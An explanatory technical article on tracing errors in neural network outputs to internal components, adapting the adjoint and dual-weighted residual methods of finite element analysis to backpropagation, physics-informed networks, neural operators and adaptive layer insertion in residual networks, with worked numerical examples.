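# Tracing an error in a neural network's output to the internal components that cause it

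## Local error, sensitivity and the quantity that matters

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a written question, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. Error attribution is the attempt to identify which layers, neurons or weights gave values that were off when an output is wrong, and how much each of them changed the result.

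Engineers who simulate physical systems have long had the same problem. A simulation of air flowing round a wing is slightly wrong at every point, but many of those errors barely affect the drag, which may be the only number the engineer wants. *A short perspective on a posteriori error control and adaptive discretizations* (Becker, Bordas and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers since the late 1970s have estimated such errors from the approximate solution alone. One branch of that work multiplies each local error by how strongly the wanted number depends on it. The same multiplication can be applied to neural networks, though with less certainty.

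### The terms

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described networks of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of units below it and applies a fixed non-linear function to that sum. The forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output. Today's language models have far more steps, and more elaborate ones, but they also compute one value after another, and one can number those values v₁, v₂ and so on.

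Anyone tracing an error first has to choose the single number whose error matters, called the quantity of interest, J. For a wing, J may be the drag or the lift. Becker and colleagues also list the average heat transfer along part of a boundary and the stress at one point. For a language model, J may be the log-probability of refusing a request. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a more ambitious choice, the probability that a model fails catastrophically.

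A component is any internal part to which one wants to assign error, such as a layer, a neuron, a learned feature or a single weight. Weights can be treated the same way as computed values because they enter the arithmetic the same way. A reference supplies the value that a component should have had. It may be an equation, a finer network, the same model before compression, or the same model's values on a second prompt. The local error e is the reference value minus the actual value. The reference may itself be wrong. For example, if an equation for airflow describes real air incorrectly, a simulation that solves the equation perfectly will still give the wrong drag.

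The remaining quantity is the sensitivity, which engineers call the adjoint. It is the derivative of J with respect to an internal value, or how many units J changes per unit of change in that value, for small changes.

### The first-order formula

Suppose that component i, given the inputs it actually received, should have produced vᵢ + eᵢ instead of vᵢ. Add eᵢ to its output and let the rest of the computation run on. Do this for every component. J is now a function of all the added errors, and it equals the network's actual J when they are all zero. For small errors a smooth function is close to its tangent, so the change in J is roughly the sum of each eᵢ times the derivative of J with respect to it. Because eᵢ goes straight on top of vᵢ, that derivative is just the sensitivity of J to vᵢ. The chain rule supplies it, by multiplying the effects of successive steps along each path from vᵢ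 to J and adding up the paths. So:

ΔJ ≈ Σᵢ (∂J/∂vᵢ) · eᵢ

Each term of the sum is one component's contribution, its local error multiplied by its sensitivity. Whatever the sum misses is the remainder. (The eᵢ would also shift a little as earlier corrections changed a component's inputs. That shift involves products of errors, and it goes into the remainder too.)

A component's local error is defined given the inputs it actually received. This matters because an error in an early layer changes every later value that depends on it. If one compares two complete runs and takes the difference at every layer as that layer's local error, the sum counts the early error again at each later layer it affects. Adding up contributions makes sense when each local error includes only what the component itself introduced, or when no component in the sum feeds another.

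For some problems the formula has no remainder. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proves one such case, in which the error in a linear J exactly equals an adjoint vector times the residual (the amount by which an approximate solution fails to satisfy its equation). Neural networks contain many non-linear steps, so in general the formula does have a remainder for them.

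### One backward pass gives every sensitivity

The slow way to find the sensitivities is to change each value slightly in turn, rerun the rest of the computation and measure how much J changes, which takes a million runs for a million values.

The backward pass starts from the other end. The sensitivity of J to itself is 1. Now take any value v, and suppose that every later value w computed directly from v already has its sensitivity. Then

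∂J/∂v = Σ_w (∂J/∂w) · (∂w/∂v)

where the sum runs over those later values. The factor ∂w/∂v concerns a single arithmetic step and is easy to work out. Going through the computation in reverse order guarantees that the later sensitivities are always ready, and since the procedure uses each link between two values only once, one sweep does the whole job.

*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, credits Phil Wolfe with observing that this sweep takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, however many parameters there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that a full gradient often takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as one evaluation. The saving depends on J being one number, because a second quantity of interest needs a second backward pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine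 learning* (2015) therefore recommends the reverse order for functions with many inputs and few outputs.

The backward pass needs extra memory because the factors ∂w/∂v generally depend on values from the forward pass, so the program has to keep those values. To save memory, it can store only some of them and recompute the rest. In an example from the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), dropping one block's stored output raises the computation to 1.25 times the standard amount.

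This procedure is called backpropagation, and it is already used to train neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues defined J as the total training error, half the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs, and used its derivatives to adjust the weights. Tracing an error uses the same procedure with a different J.

### A worked example

Suppose two components produce a = 0.1 and b = 1, and the next step computes s = 3a + 0.1b = 0.4. The reference values are a = 0.2 and b = 2, so the local errors are 0.1 in a and 1 in b.

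In the first case, J = s, the sensitivities are 3 and 0.1, so the contributions are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for b. The error in b is ten times the size of the error in a but contributes a third as much. Someone who ranked the components by local error alone would repair the wrong one first. Ranking by sensitivity alone works here, but it would fail if a were correct, because a component with no local error contributes nothing, however sensitive J is to it. The sum of the contributions, 0.4, is also exact, since correcting both values gives s = 0.8.

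Now let J = s², which is currently 0.16. The backward pass starts with 1 at J. The derivative of s² is 2s, so s has sensitivity 0.8, a has 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and b has 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Multiplying the sensitivities of a and b by their local errors gives estimated effects of 0.24 and 0.08. To find the true effects, we put in the reference values and recompute J.

| Value corrected | Estimated change in J | True change in J | Gap |
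|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| b only | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The gaps in the top two rows come from curvature. The estimate uses the slope of s² at s = 0.4, but the slope increases with s. The estimate is therefore off by 0.3², or 0.09, when a correction moves s by 0.3, and by only 0.01 when it moves s by 0.1.

Curvature accounts for 0.10 of the 0.16 missing from the bottom row. The other 0.06 is interaction, the amount by which the effect of correcting both values together (0.48) exceeds the sum of the effects of correcting each alone (0.33 + 0.09). It arises because correcting a raises s, and the same correction to b has a larger effect at a higher s. Any rule for dividing the 0.06 between the two components is a convention, because the effect of each correction depends on the order. Correcting a first gives 0.33 for a and 0.15 for b,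 while correcting b first gives 0.09 for b and 0.39 for a.

Both effects shrink quickly as the local errors get smaller. If those errors were a tenth as large, the estimate would fall tenfold to 0.032 and the remainder a hundredfold to 0.0016.

### The model's error and the estimate's error

This example involves two different errors. The model's error in J is 0.48, the difference between the J it gives and the J it would give with the reference values in place. The estimate's error is 0.16, the part of that difference that the first-order sum does not account for.

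Neither size is a good guide to the other. If J = s again, but the local error in b is −3 instead of 1, the contributions are 0.3 and −0.3. They cancel, so J is exactly right although both components are wrong, and the estimate is exact too. In the opposite case, J = s², a and b are both zero, and the reference values are the same as before. The slope of s² at zero is zero, so the formula assigns each component a contribution of zero and the estimate misses the entire true change in J, which is 0.64.

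The usual measure of the estimate's accuracy is the effectivity index, which is the estimated error divided by the true error. Becker and colleagues want it close to 1. In the worked example it is 0.32 / 0.48, about 0.67, and with local errors a tenth as large it is about 0.95. An index near 1 doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are right, because their errors can cancel in the sum. The ranking can also be correct when the index is poor. In the example, the estimates 0.24 and 0.08 are both too low, but they put a and b in the right order. Similarly, Becker and colleagues report that in practice, estimators that overstate the error in some regions can still guide engineers to good places to refine a simulation.

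The index requires the true error, which is unknown in a simulation because nobody has the exact solution. A neural network is easier to deal with when a reference value is available, because one can often substitute that value and run the network again (called activation patching in the study of language models). But this takes a separate run for each component, and the formula is used to avoid those runs.

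### What training leaves open

The method needs a reference and a sensitivity for each component, and some control of the remainder, whether from a bound on the curvature, small local errors or a direct check. A trained network provides only the sensitivities, which its training software can compute for any J that varies smoothly with the internal values. Ordinary training does not limit the remainder or provide a reference for the internal values.

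Training compares a network's final outputs with desired outputs. For the hidden units in between, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986, the "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The backward pass gives each hidden unit a derivative, which shows the direction in which a small change in that unit would reduce the training error, but not what value the unit should have had.

A hidden unit's value can change without changing what the network computes. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 2 and passes it through a weight of 3, so the next unit receives 6. The hidden unit uses the common non-linear function that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If everything coming into it is doubled and the outgoing weight is halved, it outputs 4, the weight is 1.5 and the next unit still receives 6. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states the general result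 that rescaling a hidden unit by a positive factor in this way changes its value but not the network's function.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much hidden values can vary without affecting the output, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers and no non-linear function, so for an input x its hidden values are W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel in the product. The hidden values, however, can change almost arbitrarily. For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, the paper presents weights that solve the task perfectly and produce hidden values that form the shape of an elephant when plotted.

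They also found that networks have far less of this freedom when they must withstand noise in their weights, and that their hidden values must then reflect the task. Requiring a network to perform well on new inputs, or to withstand noise in its inputs, does not restrict it in this way. Even in the most constrained solutions, those with the smallest weights, the hidden values are fixed only up to a rotation or reflection, so the similarities between items are determined but the value of any one unit is not.

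Evidence suggests that ordinary training can give networks different internals even when they behave the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. It then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network, by swapping in those units' values from another input and checking whether the output followed in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

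Their result for language models is less clear. They compared five models with the design of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They counted how many attention heads, the parts that move information between words, each model needed. With a 95% success threshold, some models needed two heads and others needed three, but at another threshold all five needed two. The count also changed from two to three and back during the second half of one model's training, while accuracy stayed the same.

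*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions match any set of training examples but differ on other inputs. The training data therefore may not determine the correct J for a new question, let alone the correct value of a neuron.

This freedom limits what can serve as a reference. If the second version of the rescaled unit above is the reference for the first, the local error is 4 − 2 = 2 and the sensitivity of the next unit's input is 3. The formula then gives a contribution of 6 to the error in that input, even though the input was already correct. The problem disappears if the reference comes from the same network, such as its values on another prompt. Rescaling the unit then doubles the local error and halves the sensitivity, so the contribution stays the same.

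## Solving a differential equation, with finite elements and with a network

A differential equation can be used to check an approximate solution at every point, while ordinary training provides no such check for the inside of a network. Substituting the approximate solution into the equation gives a residual, which shows where the solution fails to satisfy the equation and by how much, even if the true solution is unknown. In 2001 Becker and Rannacher set out the dual-weighted residual method, a general way to estimate the error in one quantity of interest by multiplying this residual by an adjoint (or "dual") solution. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the method's later uses, from fluid flow and elasticity to sea ice and financial mathematics.

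### An exact formula for the error

A stretched string that sags under a load is a simple case. If f(x) is the load at each point x, and the string runs from 0 to 1, its displacement u satisfies −u″ = f, with u zero at both ends. Multiplying by any function v that is also zero at both ends, and integrating by parts, gives

∫ u′v′ dx = ∫ f v dx

For an approximate solution ũ the two sides generally differ. The difference is the residual weighted by v:

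ρ(v) = ∫ f v dx − ∫ ũ′v′ dx

Now choose a linear quantity of interest J, such as the average displacement. The adjoint z is the function, again zero at both ends, that satisfies ∫ v′z′ dx = J(v) for every v. With v = u − ũ this becomes

J(u) − J(ũ) = ∫ (u − ũ)′z′ dx = ∫ f z dx − ∫ ũ′z′ dx = ρ(z)

where the second step uses the first equation with z in place of v. The error in J therefore equals the residual weighted by the adjoint, exactly. For the string, z(x) is the amount by which J would rise per unit of extra load at x, and the residual is the load that ũ fails to account for, so this is local error times sensitivity with no remainder. The derivation does not depend on how anyone obtained ũ, which is why it also works for a neural network.

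The classical way to obtain ũ is the finite element method. It cuts the interval into cells, which meet at nodes, and approximates u by a straight line on each cell. It sets the heights at the nodes so that ρ(v) = 0 for every v that also consists of straight lines on those cells. Because of this property, called Galerkin orthogonality, subtracting any such function z_h from the adjoint z does not change the result, so ρ(z − z_h) = ρ(z). It also means that solving for the adjoint on the same cells as the solution, which would take the least computation, gives an error estimate of zero however wrong the solution is.

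### Two cells and two goals

Let the load be 1 everywhere and the nodes be 0, 1/4 and 1. The true solution is u = x(1 − x)/2. The finite element solution, u_h, consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 1/4 at a height of 3/32, which matches the true solution there. Between the nodes, the true curve lies above the lines, by up to 0.008 in the left cell and 0.070 in the right.

Suppose first that J is the integral of u over the whole interval. The true value is 1/12, or 0.0833, and u_h gives 3/64, or 0.0469, so the error is 0.0365. The adjoint satisfies −z″ = 1, so here it is the same curve as u. Let z_h be the piecewise straight function that agrees with z at the nodes. On each cell u_h has a constant slope and z − z_h is zero at both ends, so the slope term in ρ drops out and only the load is left. A cell of length h then contributes

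∫ 1 · (z − z_h) dx = h³/12

That is 0.0013 for the left cell and 0.0352 for the right, and the sum is the true error.

Now let J be the integral over (0, 1/4) only. The adjoint satisfies −z″ = 1 in the left cell and −z″ = 0 in the right. It is therefore a straight line in the right cell, so z − z_h is zero there and the cell contributes nothing. The left cell contributes 0.0013, which is again the whole error in J. The maximum error in u_h is nine times as large in the right cell as in the left, but the right cell's error has no effect on this J.

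Subtracting z_h first changes how the total is split between the cells, but not the total itself. Without the subtraction, the first J gives −0.0221 for the left cell and 0.0586 for the right. These also add up to 0.0365, but going by them, refining the left cell would make J worse. In two or more dimensions, a careless split can get worse as the mesh gets finer, with large positive and negative contributions that mostly cancel. Engineers therefore compare the sum of the contributions' absolute values with the absolute value of the total, and want a ratio close to 1. Here the ratio is 1 with the subtraction and 2.2 without it.

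The contributions drive a loop with four steps, which Endtmayer and colleagues give as the basic algorithm: solve the equation on the current mesh, estimate the error, mark the cells that contribute most, and refine them. (One can also merge cells that contribute little.) The loop then starts again on the new mesh. In the example it would split the right cell for the first goal and the left cell for the second. Each choice would be nearly or entirely useless for the other goal:

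| Mesh | Error in the integral over (0, 1) | Error in the integral over (0, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original two cells | 0.0365 | 0.0013 |
| Right cell split in half | 0.0101 | 0.0013 |
| Left cell split in half | 0.0355 | 0.0003 |

After the right cell is split in two, each half contributes 0.0044 to the first error, and the left cell still contributes 0.0013. The next round would split both halves again, reducing the error to 0.0035.

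### Approximating the adjoint

In practice both z and u are unknown, so one has to approximate z, and the effectivity index (estimate divided by true error) is generally no longer 1. If the adjoint is computed on the same two cells, the two terms of ρ are both 3/64, so they cancel and the index is zero. If each cell is cut in half for the adjoint alone, the estimate is 0.0273 and the index is 0.75. Approximating the adjoint with parabolas instead of straight lines would give an index of exactly 1, but only because this adjoint is a parabola or a straight line on each cell.

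A finer adjoint can take more computation than the original solution. Engineers therefore usually solve for the adjoint on the existing cells and then fit smoother curves through the result. This often gives excellent estimates but no guaranteed bound.

For non-linear equations the error formula acquires further terms. Endtmayer and colleagues prove an identity that holds for any approximate solution ũ and any approximate adjoint z̃, provided the equation and J are smooth enough. With ρ for the residual of ũ, and ρ* for the amount by which z̃ fails to satisfy the adjoint equation, it amounts to

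J(u) − J(ũ) = ρ(z̃) + ½[ρ(z − z̃) + ρ*(u − ũ)] + R

The remainder R contains only products of three errors, so it shrinks about eightfold when the errors in ũ and z̃ halve. Only the first term is directly computable. For a finite element solution with an adjoint from the same space, Galerkin orthogonality makes this term zero, so the estimate has to come from the bracket, which contains the unknown u and z. For a neural network, the first term is usually not zero, and the network estimators described below compute it.

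### When a network supplies the solution

A network can represent the solution u of a differential equation directly, taking a position as input and returning the approximate value of u there. A physics-informed neural network learns by minimising the squared residual at sample points, called collocation points, plus a penalty for wrong values on the boundary. The Deep Ritz method uses a similar penalty but replaces the squared residual with an energy that the true solution minimises. For the string, this energy is ∫ (½u′² − fu) dx.

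Minakowski and Richter (2021), in *A priori and a posteriori error estimates for the Deep Ritz method*, distinguish four sources of error in such a solution. The boundary penalty alters the problem slightly, the network cannot represent every function, the sample points only approximate the integral, and the optimiser may stop short of the minimum. No bound worked out in advance covers the optimiser's error. The weighted residual includes all four errors because it depends only on the function the trained network computes. It needs one extra term for the network's nonzero values on the boundary.

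Galerkin orthogonality fails because the sum of two functions a network can compute is not always a function it can compute. For example, a network with one hidden unit can compute tanh(x) or tanh(x + 1), but not their sum. Govoeyi and Richter (2026), in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*, derive a weaker property that still holds. At an exact minimum of the energy, the residual is zero when weighted by any function that describes how the network's output would change under a small change in its weights. These functions generally differ from those the network can compute. Even a crude adjoint from another source can therefore give a useful error estimate.

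For the string, suppose a network with a single sine unit has so far learned ũ = 0.1 sin(πx), and J is the integral over the whole interval. The true error in J is 0.0197. Approximating the adjoint by straight lines between nodes at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 gives an estimate of 0.0178, an index of 0.90. The same adjoint would give an estimate of zero for a finite element solution on those nodes.

If training continues until the coefficient reaches its best value, 4/π³ or about 0.129, the true error falls to 0.0012, but the estimate falls to 0.0003 and the index to about 0.22. For this J, the estimate equals one quarter of the sum of the errors in u at the three inner nodes. It is accurate while ũ is too low everywhere, but poor once the error changes sign between nodes. At this coefficient, the residual weighted by sin(πx) is also exactly zero, so an adjoint made from the same sine unit would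 give an error estimate of zero.

### How accurate the estimates are

Minakowski and Richter computed the adjoint with finite elements on very coarse meshes. Their first test was the equation −Δu = 1, the two-dimensional counterpart of the loaded string, on an L-shaped region, and J was the value of u at one point. They followed the true error and the estimate through training for two network designs and for both kinds of loss. The indices below come from their printed errors and estimates. (Their own tables print the ratio the other way up, as error divided by estimate.)

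| Training epoch | Adjoint on 12 cells | Adjoint on 48 cells | Adjoint on 768 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.05 |

Even the 12-cell adjoint, with only five unknown values, gave estimates within a factor of two of the true error. Minakowski and Richter consider the 48-cell mesh accurate enough, which seems generous because its estimate at epoch 1,500 was less than half the true error. The 768-cell results are very good, but the "true" error is calculated from a finely meshed simulation that gives J as 0.1024, with a stated uncertainty of 0.0020. The errors in the table range from 0.003 to 0.019, so this uncertainty could change some of the indices a great deal. The close agreement in the last column suggests that the reference value is more accurate than stated.

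The second test has an exact solution and avoids this problem. It uses the Stokes equations for slow, viscous flow on a disc, and J is the integral of one velocity component along a line. The paper tabulates the index at four points in training, with values of 0.96, 0.92, 1.23 and 0.90.

They propose using the estimate to decide when to stop training. This could work better than training for a fixed number of epochs, because longer training did not steadily reduce the error in J. In the run with the 768-cell adjoint, the error was 0.019 at epoch 500, −0.005 at 1,000 and −0.009 at 1,500. However, an error that changes sign can be briefly close to zero while the solution is still poor, and a rule based on a single small estimate could stop training at that point.

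A user who wants several quantities would normally need an adjoint for each. Chakraborty, Wick and colleagues (2021), in *Multigoal-Oriented Dual-Weighted-Residual Error Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks*, follow earlier finite element work and combine the quantities into a single goal, which needs only one adjoint. They divide each quantity by the size of its computed value, multiply it by a chosen weight, give it the sign of its error and add the results. The error in the combined goal is then a weighted sum of absolute relative errors, so an overestimate of drag cannot cancel an underestimate of lift. The signs depend on the true values. The tests had exact or reference values to supply them, but in ordinary use one would have to estimate the signs first.

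They used networks for both the solution and the adjoint. Their tests included a family of non-linear equations on two opposite quarters of a disc, and the Navier–Stokes equations for steady flow with six goals, including drag and lift, in two combinations. They plotted the effectivity indices and described them as close to 1 with more than about 1,000 collocation points. The results were worse with fewer points, especially for the more strongly non-linear equations.

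Part of the theory in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper is weak. They start from the finite element form of the error identity, where Galerkin orthogonality has removed ρ(z̃), and then replace the unknown z − z̃ with z̃. The resulting estimate, ρ(z̃), is reasonable for a network, but the general identity of Endtmayer and colleagues justifies it better. Chakraborty and colleagues also state, without proof, that the estimate is never smaller than the true error, but in their own test on a problem whose exact solution is unknown, they describe it as smaller at first and larger later. They took the reference values in that test from another network, trained on 10,000 points.

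### Choosing training points by their effect on J

Solving the adjoint with finite elements reintroduces a mesh, and meshes become unmanageable in high dimensions, where networks are most attractive. Govoeyi and Richter point out that an earlier scheme by Roth, Schröder and Wick, which computes the solution with finite elements and the adjoint with a network, has the same drawback. Govoeyi and Richter's estimator uses networks for both, and they also use it to choose where to sample the equation during training.

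Reading off ρ(z̃) point by point gave an accurate total in their first test, but the local values had large positive and negative swings, much like the −0.0221 and 0.0586 in the two-cell example. The remedy is again to subtract something from the adjoint that doesn't change the total. They subtract a second adjoint network, made by copying in the inner weights of the solution network, freezing them and training only the outer weights on the adjoint equation. At an exact minimum of the energy, the residual weighted by this second network would be zero. In practice the training is unfinished and the integrals are approximate, so the subtraction changes the total a little, but it makes the swings much smaller.

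The procedure is the estimate, mark and refine loop with sample points in place of cells. It trains the solution network for a few hundred epochs on randomly placed points, computes the local values, and draws new points with probability proportional to the absolute size of those values. Training then continues on the new points. The first test was a smooth problem on a square, with J the integral over the whole square. The simple estimate followed the true error closely, including a change of sign near epoch 220. After resampling at epoch 200, the error in J fell faster and ended lower than with uniform sampling.

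All five test problems showed an improvement. The largest stated gain, about a factor of ten, was on a five-dimensional shell, though the curves there were noisy even after averaging over ten epochs. The paper gives the effectivity index only as approximately 1 and in plots. The size of the gains is uncertain because the compared runs started from different random weights and already differed before the resampling, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs.

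Crowding points into one area causes a further problem in the Deep Ritz examples. The Deep Ritz loss approximates an integral, so without compensating weights, the crowding changes which function minimises it. An ordinary physics-informed loss is zero for the exact solution wherever the points lie, so moving them changes only what training emphasises. Govoeyi and Richter note that the Deep Ritz loss should include such weights, but the loss they print has none, and they leave the reformulation to later work.

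They also do not explain why such rough adjoints give such accurate estimates. The sine example suggests a partial answer. Early in training, the error may be broad and smooth, and a coarse adjoint is enough to measure such an error. If so, the estimates should become less reliable as the network approaches its best fit, unless the adjoint also improves.

### Correcting the answer of a neural operator

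Each network described so far solves one equation with one load and must be retrained for a new load. A neural operator learns the map from a problem to its solution, for example from the stiffness at every point of a material to its deformation under a force. It trains on solutions from a conventional solver and can then solve new cases very quickly. Cao, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues (2022), in *Residual-Based Error Correction for Neural Operator Accelerated Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Inverse Problems*, describe a limit on the accuracy of such networks. In theory, a large enough network can be as accurate as one likes, but in practice adding data and layers eventually stops helping and can even make the result worse.

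To correct the network's prediction after training, they put it into the equation and compute the residual. They then linearize the equation around the prediction and solve one linear problem for the change that would remove the residual. Under mild conditions, this is one step of Newton's method, the standard iteration for non-linear equations. When the prediction is fairly close to the true solution, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error.

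For example, take the single equation u + u³ = 2, whose solution is u = 1, and suppose the network predicts 0.9. The left side is then 1.629, which is 0.371 too small. Its slope at 0.9 is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, so the correction is 0.371/3.43 = 0.108. The corrected answer is 1.008, which reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.008. If the network had predicted 0.99, an error ten times smaller, the same step would leave an error of about 0.00008, which is about a hundred times smaller than 0.008.

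Cao and colleagues tested the correction on inverse problems, which infer unknown properties of a system from noisy measurements. One test inferred a coefficient in a reaction–diffusion equation with a cubic term, and the other inferred the stiffness of a rubber-like material from its displacement. Such inference calls the solver many times, so a fast network saves a lot of computation. But they also proved a bound suggesting that small errors in the operator can become large errors in the inferred result, particularly when the measurements are numerous and precise. In both tests, the operators missed some distinctive features of the correct result even at their maximum accuracy. With the correction, they recovered these features consistently. The correction requires one linear solve per prediction, while a conventional non-linear solver needs several, so it saves more time on problems where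 the conventional method needs more solves.

This correction computes the change in the whole solution, which gives the change in any J. The adjoint method computes the change in one J directly, and the two answers agree to first order. Each method takes one linear solve. The correction is more useful for repairing predictions because it improves every quantity at once. The adjoint shows which places contribute to the error in the chosen quantity.

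### Places in the domain and parts of the network

With finite elements, locating the error in the domain nearly identifies the component responsible. The height at a node affects the solution only in the cells that touch it, so a large error contribution from one cell points to a few heights and shows where to add more nodes. In a network with tanh or sine units, changing one weight generally changes the output over the whole domain. A large contribution from one corner of the L-shaped region might come from too few sample points there, or from any combination of weights in any layer.

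The backward pass could compute the derivative of the estimate with respect to each weight. This would give a sensitivity for each weight but no local error, because the equation specifies how u must behave at each point, not what value any weight should have.

Minakowski and Richter's estimator uses only the values and slopes of the function that the network computes. It therefore works for any network design, which they rightly count as an advantage, but it cannot locate a fault inside the network. Rescaling a hidden unit, as in the earlier example, changes the unit's value but not the function, so the estimate stays the same at every point. Assigning the error to layers requires an equation for the hidden values, in which each layer is a step.

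## Deciding where a residual network needs another layer

Residual networks, a common design for deep networks, have such an equation. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the values it received:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + hₖ F(xₖ₋₁, θₖ)

Here xₖ stands for all the hidden values after layer k, θₖ for the layer's weights, and hₖ for a step size, which is 1 in an ordinary residual network. The formula is also Euler's method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = F(x, θ(t)). Euler's method takes the slope at the start of a step and follows it in a straight line to the end. If t measures depth in the network, each layer is one step. Using more, shorter steps brings the network closer to a neural ODE, a continuous network whose hidden values and weights follow curves.

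Given the same input, a layer should produce the values that the continuous network reaches over the same stretch of depth. Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev (2026), in *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs*, use these values as a reference to decide where to add layers, much as engineers decide where to refine a mesh.

### Two layers as two steps

Suppose a network has a single hidden value x, with F(x) = x, and two layers, one covering depths 0 to 1/4 and the other 1/4 to 1. Over a stretch of length h, the continuous network multiplies the value by eʰ, while a layer multiplies it by 1 + h. Starting from 1, the two layers give 1.25 × 1.75 = 2.188, and the continuous network gives e, or 2.718. If J is the output, the error is 0.531.

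The first layer should have produced 1.284 instead of 1.25, a local error of 0.034. The second layer multiplies this error by 1.75, so the first layer contributes 0.060 to the total error. The second layer received 1.25 and should have produced 2.646, so its local error is 0.459. Its sensitivity is 1 because its output is J, so it contributes the full 0.459. The two contributions add up to 0.518, which leaves 0.013 of the total error unaccounted for. Splitting the second layer into two half-steps reduces the total error to 0.355, while splitting the first reduces it only to 0.503.

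### The ideal network

The weights in this example are fixed. In a trained network they are not, so the reference has to supply ideal weights as well as ideal hidden values. Hintermüller and colleagues define the ideal network as one that minimises

J = loss + (λ/2) ∫ (|θ|² + |dθ/dt|²) dt

The loss is the usual training error. The integral penalises large weights and weights that change quickly with depth, and λ sets its strength. With this penalty, the paper can prove that an ideal network exists and that its weights vary continuously with depth. Existence is hard to prove without the penalty on quick changes.

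An ideal network satisfies three equations:

- The state equation, dx/dt = F(x, θ), describes how the hidden values develop from the input.
- The adjoint equation, −dp/dt = (∂F/∂x)ᵀp, runs from the output back to the input. Here p is the sensitivity of the loss to the hidden values at each depth, and its final value is the derivative of the loss with respect to the final hidden values.
- The gradient equation, λ(θ − d²θ/dt²) = −(∂F/∂θ)ᵀp, with dθ/dt zero at both ends, states that the loss and the penalty pull equally hard on the weights at every depth. No small change in the weights can then improve J to first order.

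A network with finitely many layers satisfies stepwise versions of the state, adjoint and gradient equations. One forward pass solves the state equation, and one backward pass solves the adjoint equation. Solving the gradient equation takes thousands of training iterations. Hintermüller and colleagues train first with Adam, a form of gradient descent, and then with BFGS, which also estimates curvature. They stop when the gradient falls below a set tolerance. The weights vary linearly between layers, and each layer uses the value at the middle of its interval.

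An earlier paper, *An optimal control framework for adaptive neural ODEs* (2024) by Joubine Aghili and Olga Mula, also used residual estimates to choose steps. Hintermüller and colleagues describe that method as refining the state and adjoint solutions separately within each round of training. Their own method treats all three equations as one problem and estimates the error in J itself.

### Three residuals for each layer

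The stepwise solution does not satisfy the continuous equations exactly, so each interval has three residuals. The paper adapts the dual-weighted residual identity to this setting:

J(ideal) − J(network) = ½ Σₖ (ρ_state[p* − p] + ρ_adj[x* − x] + ρ_grad[θ* − θ]) + R

The asterisks mark the ideal values. The formula multiplies the residual of the state equation by the error in the sensitivities, that of the adjoint equation by the error in the hidden values, and that of the gradient equation by the error in the weights θ. The remainder R again contains only products of three errors. J may have several minima, and hence several ideal networks, but R is small only for one close to the trained network.

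The ideal values are unknown, so the method replaces them with smoothed versions of the network's own values. The hidden values and sensitivities change in steps from layer to layer, and the method joins them with straight lines. The weights already follow straight lines, so on each interval the method fits a parabola that matches the weights at both ends and takes its starting slope from the previous interval. The method uses the gap between each smoothed curve and the original as an estimate of the unknown error. The indicator for an interval is the sum of the absolute values of its three weighted residuals, so they cannot cancel.

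When the weights barely change within an interval, the state and adjoint parts are almost equal. Including the factor ½, together they contribute about

½ |Δx · Δp|

where Δx and Δp are the changes in the hidden values and in their sensitivities across the layer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products over all training examples. An interval therefore tends to get a large indicator when both the hidden values and their effect on the loss change a great deal there.

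In the two-layer example, the second layer raises x by 0.9375 while the sensitivity falls from 1.75 to 1, which gives an estimated error contribution of 0.352. The first layer contributes 0.055. The ranking is right, but the total of 0.406 is only 0.77 of the true error. R is exactly zero because the example is linear, so the whole shortfall comes from using smoothed network values in place of the ideal ones. Splitting the second layer raises the effectivity index to 0.85.

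### Marking intervals and inserting layers

The cautious rule splits only the interval with the largest indicator. Dörfler marking, which Willy Dörfler introduced for finite elements in 1996, can split several at once, because it selects the smallest set of intervals whose indicators add up to at least a chosen fraction of the total. In the example, the three indicators after the first split are 0.059, 0.121 and 0.121. With a fraction of one half, the selected indicators must add up to at least 0.150, so Dörfler marking selects both intervals with an indicator of 0.121.

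The method adds a new layer at the midpoint of each marked interval and sets its weights to the average of the weights at the two ends. The larger network initially computes nearly the same function as before, with two half-steps in place of one. Training then resumes on the whole network, and the process repeats until the network reaches a maximum number of layers.

Because everything is retrained, the effect of splitting an interval is less predictable than that of refining a mesh for fixed data. A split often raises the local indicators at first, and training then usually lowers them. But in 19 of the 20 runs on the paper's simpler task, at least one split produced two intervals whose combined indicator, even after retraining, was at least as large as that of the interval they replaced.

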